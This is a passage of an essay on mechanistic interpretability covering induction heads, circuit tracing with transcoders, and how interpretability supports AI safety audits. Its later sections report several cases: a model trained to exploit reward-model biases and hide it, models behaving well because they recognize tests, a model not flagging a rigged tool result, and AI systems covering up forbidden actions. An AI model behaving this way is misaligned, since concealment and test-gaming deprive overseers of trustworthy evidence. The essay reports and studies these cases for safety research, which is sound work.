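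In every model with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats is equivalent to giving the correct token one and a half times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the overall training curve. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed neither the abrupt growth nor the bump.

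Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so the researchers also intervened on the models. They changed the architecture so that each token's key, the vector attention heads use to match it with later tokens, could include some of the previous token's key. This change makes induction possible in a one-layer model, and one-layer models with it did develop in-context learning. Deeper models with the change developed it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from small trained models and found that, in models without neuron layers, induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning.

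Olsson and colleagues did not run these removals on their full-scale models, where the computation required grows faster than the model's size. The evidence for those models is mainly the matching timing and some striking examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences, as the definition of an induction head requires, but also attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. They call the evidence for large models correlational and point out that other kinds of cooperation between heads could form during the same period of training and matter more as models grow.

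Later work confirmed that induction heads exist in larger models, including Meta's OPT-66B, but weakened the claim about their importance. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured how well models perform a task after seeing a few examples. They found that performance depends more on "function vector" heads, which carry a representation of the task, than on induction heads, especially in larger models. Many function vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. Olsson's team used a different measure, loss over ordinary text, so both results can be right. Even if induction heads are the main mechanism when in-context learning first appears, they may not be by the end of training.

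### Tracing a single answer

Neuron layers remained the main gap in tracing circuits. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder trained to approximate a neuron layer's output from its input. Researchers can therefore substitute the transcoder for the layer when they trace a circuit.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this to draw attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others as a model produced one particular token. They began by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to every neuron layer from there on:

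$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^\ell$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. $\hat y^\ell$ is the imitation of that layer's neuron outputs. In an 18-layer research model, a version with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The team excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. They trained 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, but the reconstruction error was higher, at 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the research model.

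A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain it directly. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that correct the difference at every layer. They also freeze the attention patterns by recording how much each head attended to each token in the original model and holding those values fixed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

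With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, so the graph accounts for everything that made the feature active, including the error terms.

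Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm removes those with little effect on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behavior explained by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand. Finally, they suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues note that most of this procedure also works with ordinary neurons, so it doesn't depend on how the dispute about superposition is resolved.

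### Dallas, rabbits and sums

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin." It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin." When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, the capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento." This is strong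 evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer, as it would if the model reasoned in two steps.

A less expected finding was that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before starting a line, although it writes one word at a time and could improvise until the line's end. Given a first line ending in "grab it," Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break between them. These features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the second line, which led into a comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing and replacing them changed the ending, but only when researchers did so at the line break. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, the new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model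 doesn't always plan or because the transcoder didn't capture the features.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that estimates the sum at around 92 and another that computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to 6.

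Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the method worked on them. They estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap in circuit tracing is in explaining attention, which the method freezes. In the Aunt Sally example, it shows that Haiku wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the attention head attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that on this example the method is a step back from the 2021 work. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option but not how it identified that option as correct.

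In principle, researchers can split the attention score between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic's team took up this approach in a follow-up paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

Error terms also leave gaps in the graph, because they influence features but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. The transcoder fits worst on unusual prompts like this one. Almost all of the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

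Graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model made something up, researchers have to know that those features should have been active.

A graph may be wrong even about what it includes, because the transcoder is trained to match each layer's output and may compute that output differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers.

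*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, identified one reason these transcoders can misrepresent a model's computation, using a small logical model whose true circuit was known. A cross-layer feature can write directly to a late layer, so the transcoder can replace a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts. Training encourages this because it penalizes active features, and the shortcuts need fewer of them. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behavior in real language models.

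Because this bias hides intermediate steps, it gives little reason to doubt that Haiku represented Texas on the way to Austin, but more reason to doubt the direct route from Dallas to Austin in the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues had counted short paths as an advantage of their method because such paths are easier to read. On one test prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders.

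### Later graphs, and comparisons between models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, then published replications and extensions on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that accepts images and text. The method still relied on human experts to turn each graph into a circuit.

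*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated that step. The system groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then has a language model write and score a description of each group. It recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analyzed. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it also found groups of features responsible for the success of a prompt designed to extract harmful advice.

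People can also use these graphs without understanding them. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examined models that answer questions from documents they are given. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers unfaithful to the documents, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two by their graphs' structure.

An attribution graph describes one output of one model. To compare models, Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. These are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct several sets of activations from one shared dictionary. In a practice called model diffing, researchers can train a crosscoder on, for example, a model before and after it becomes a chat assistant. Each feature then has a direction in both versions, and if one direction has almost no length, the extra training may have added or removed the feature. Julian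 Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that the sparsity penalty can shrink one of the directions to nothing even when both models have the feature, so a feature that the original model already had can look as if the extra training added it.

### Could a random network look just as convincing?

Méloux and colleagues made a more general criticism in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025), whose title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. They argued that many interpretability methods, including some that use interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They concluded that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

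Circuit tracing gives researchers many chances to make this kind of error. They choose which prompts to present, group the features by hand and usually report the range of layers in which an intervention has the largest effect. They often push features to negative values, which never occur in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the way the intervention works also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. For that reason, they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

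The evidence from the Dallas experiment is fairly strong. A random network has no state capitals to recall, and replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento", the one correct capital out of fifty. Strong "California" features might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that normally reached "Austin" another way, but the suppression results make that less likely. The evidence for induction heads is stronger still, because Olsson and colleagues applied the same test to networks that should fail it. The test found no induction heads in one-layer models, and found them in deeper models only once training reached the critical window.

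Most attribution graphs have no comparison of that kind. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, makes a partial one. The researchers took its 86 target features from their own case studies, but they did not hand-pick the connections they tested within each graph. For each connection tested, they removed the earlier feature in the original model and compared the effect with the graph's prediction. The predictions were about as accurate as those reported for language models.

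## How was this work meant to make AI safer, and has it?

Olah's reasons for expecting interpretability to make AI safer predate most of its results. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger set them out in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long exchanges with him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) Olah called the summary pretty accurate, though he credited many of the ideas to colleagues. It lists four ways to use an understanding of networks, in his order of importance: auditing models before release, designing them deliberately, giving them feedback on how they reach answers, and studying them for knowledge instead of letting them act.

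### The four hopes of 2019

In an audit, developers would inspect a finished model to see whether it had learned what they intended. If it had not, they could discard it and train another, which Olah compared to a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot. Hubinger added that this works as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. The argument was therefore much weaker for a model that was hiding its goal than for one that had picked up the wrong goal by accident.

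Engineers would improve models by deliberate design instead of trial and error. If they knew why a model worked, they could also better predict where it would fail. Olah also expected a change in attitudes. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after seeing one proper structural analysis, they would notice when a bridge hadn't had one. Six years later, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported some progress on models built to be readable, but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems.

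Training normally rewards a model for its output. Feedback on process would also reward it for reaching that output in the right way, which people could judge if they had good interpretability tools. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already warned in 2018 that a model trained to look right in an interface may learn to fool the people using it. That would undermine auditing too, because passing an inspection is weak evidence of safety if the model has been trained to pass it.

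The most unusual proposal was microscope AI, a term coined by Nick Cammarata. People would train a model to predict data, examine its internals to see what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do with the knowledge. Olah's example was a version of Google Translate that would give users all the knowledge of language the system had implicitly acquired, rather than translations. Since nobody would act on the model's outputs, it would have far less opportunity to cause harm.

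Olah conceded that microscopes would probably not be competitive with agents, so he was mostly counting on the other three routes. He thought a developer with a large lead might be able to use microscopes instead of agents for a while.

People have since learned something from a network's internals, though the network was trained to play games rather than make predictions. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, for chess concepts that human games did not seem to contain. They discarded any that another network could not learn from examples. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating the remaining concepts and got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. The sample was small, and the filtering left out whatever was hardest to teach, but the experiment is close to what Olah had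 in mind.

### Would understanding keep up with capability?

All four hopes depend on networks staying readable as they improve. Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could follow, even if it was as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. He sketched a curve of how the difficulty would change as models improved. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, he thought, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. He expected stronger models to become clearer, as InceptionV1 was clearer than AlexNet, until they reached roughly human performance. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

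Cammarata's later experiments count against part of this explanation, since his smallest retrained networks had clean neurons for broad categories rather than confused ones. A larger problem is that the curve describes only concepts, and a model with crisp concepts can still carry out a computation too long for anyone to follow. Google DeepMind lists later developments that make this worse, including long chains of written reasoning, conversations over many turns and models that operate other software.

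Hubinger also asked whether better understanding would help people build more powerful AI sooner. Olah agreed that it probably would, but thought this harm would come with a safety benefit. If design based on understanding could beat automated trial and error, capabilities would advance faster, but the field would also have moved to a safer way of building models. If it couldn't, interpretability would do little to speed up capabilities and would still be useful for auditing.

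This reply relies on the assumption that understanding a model well enough to improve it also means understanding it well enough to control it. Partial understanding might be enough only to improve it. Olah also replied that automated methods were so far ahead in 2019 that he expected safety benefits to arrive well before any acceleration. He said he would be more cautious if interpretability were already speeding things up.

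### Could a complete list of features show that a model is safe?

An audit can find a problem, but Olah also wanted a way to show that there was none. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he gave "a model will never lie" as an example of the claims that safety requires. Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on inputs similar to those seen before, whereas this claim covers every possible input, including strange ones. Nobody can test them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>470</sup> different prompts of 100 tokens.

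A model has far fewer features than possible inputs. If researchers had a complete list of the features, they could check each one and say something about all of the model's behavior without running it on every input. *Toy Models of Superposition* had outlined this idea, called enumerative safety, the year before. Olah described it as vague and highly speculative, and said it would require solving both superposition and the problem of scale. He hoped that features would fall into families, such as neurons for a given word in a given language, so that people would not have to examine millions of them one at a time.

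The argument works only if the list of features is complete, because a missing feature might be the dangerous one. Sparse autoencoders have not come close to a complete list, as the missing London boroughs showed, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that their approximation error will go away. If Cammarata is right that neurons are readable, completeness is easier in one respect, since a model's neurons are already a known and finite list. But a description of a neuron could still leave out a rare input on which the neuron does something else.

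Even a complete list of a model's features might not show whether the model is dangerous, because features that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made this objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognizes guns, and you can't tell which by looking at the feature. He compared this to trying to judge the danger of a substance from its individual atoms.

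Elhage and colleagues anticipated part of this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They expected any model that understands the world to have features for deception, so they suggested a subtler claim, that those features play no part in certain circuits. This answers Segerie in principle but makes the task much larger. A dictionary of 34 million features has more than 500 trillion possible pairs, and a harmful plan could involve many features over many steps. I am more optimistic about enumerative safety as a source of partial checks than as a proof, but the goal in the 2023 essay was much closer to a proof.

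### From auditing games to real audits

Olah's team at OpenAI practiced auditing networks through a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The aim was to find problems reliably rather than by chance.

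In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind game of this kind with a language model. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The objective concerned reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. The group first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

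Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Access to the training data explains much of this difference, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes later experiments with AI auditors, in which a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

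Audits of real models raised a problem that the games had not, which is that a model may behave well because it recognizes a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its measured rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction representing this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had used interpretability to repair a safety test that no longer worked, but their method involved neither circuits nor a list of features.

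Single neurons have also proved useful in audits. Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in a fine-tuned model by comparing each of its neurons with its counterpart in the original. They also examined methods for removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from models, and found that most appeared only to hide it. An auditor who only asked the model questions could easily miss the difference.

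### Translating activations into text

For its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer (AV), receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error:

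$$z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had concluded that the user's real first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Olah wanted audits to work this way, with an explanation leading to a mistake that people could confirm and correct.

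In another case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out, and an attribution graph supported this account. Here the graph, the slower method, served as a check on the descriptions, much as Olah had hoped in 2023 that circuits would provide a foundation for testing higher-level claims.

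Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

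The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but it does not give the true rate of awareness. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, partly because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

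The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false statements, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Researchers can check quotations against the prompt, but they can't check a statement about what the model was considering in the same way. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several tokens. Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting change to the activations, odd answers became more common.

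They also returned to the model from the 2025 auditing game. AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder could now identify the model's hidden objective without seeing its training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The result depended on the layer, and an autoencoder trained on a later one did not reveal that the model was exploiting reward models. It also helped that the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the invented study.

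In 2023, Olah worried about relying on AI to audit AI, because the auditor might fail in the same ways as the system it was checking. That concern clearly applies to a verbalizer copied from its target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer may still report honestly when the target would not, since training rewards it for describing the activation fully. But the false statements show that this reward does not guarantee accuracy.

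### Why two leading teams changed course

Segerie argued in 2023 that using interpretability to detect deception was out of reach and that other safety work deserved more of the field's effort. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, came to share some of these doubts. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He still expected interpretability to help demonstrate misalignment, but warned that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). This seriously limits auditing as Olah first described it, because a developer about to release a model most wants to know what it means when an audit finds no problems.

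In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method that might work first, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. The team gave disappointing progress as one reason, and said that its own work on sparse autoencoders had suffered from chasing lower reconstruction error without knowing what a given error meant in practice. It also thought AGI might be only two to five years away, which made long-term research less attractive. It did not say that others should abandon the ambitious goal, only that this was one bet among several.

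A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. The team does allow some work driven by curiosity, but it recommends limiting open-ended exploration to a set period and aims for two weeks itself. Olah's group spent months on the curve detectors alone, so a limit like this would probably have prevented the work that founded the field. Whether that is a good argument against the limit depends on how much time remains to make AI safe.

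Anthropic was more hopeful in 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the aim to an MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. But on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had also moved away from seeking full understanding over the previous year, and now concentrated on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

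Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new demands than with the old program's failures. Developers have relied heavily on reading what models write as they reason, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to investigate what led to such behavior.

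Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
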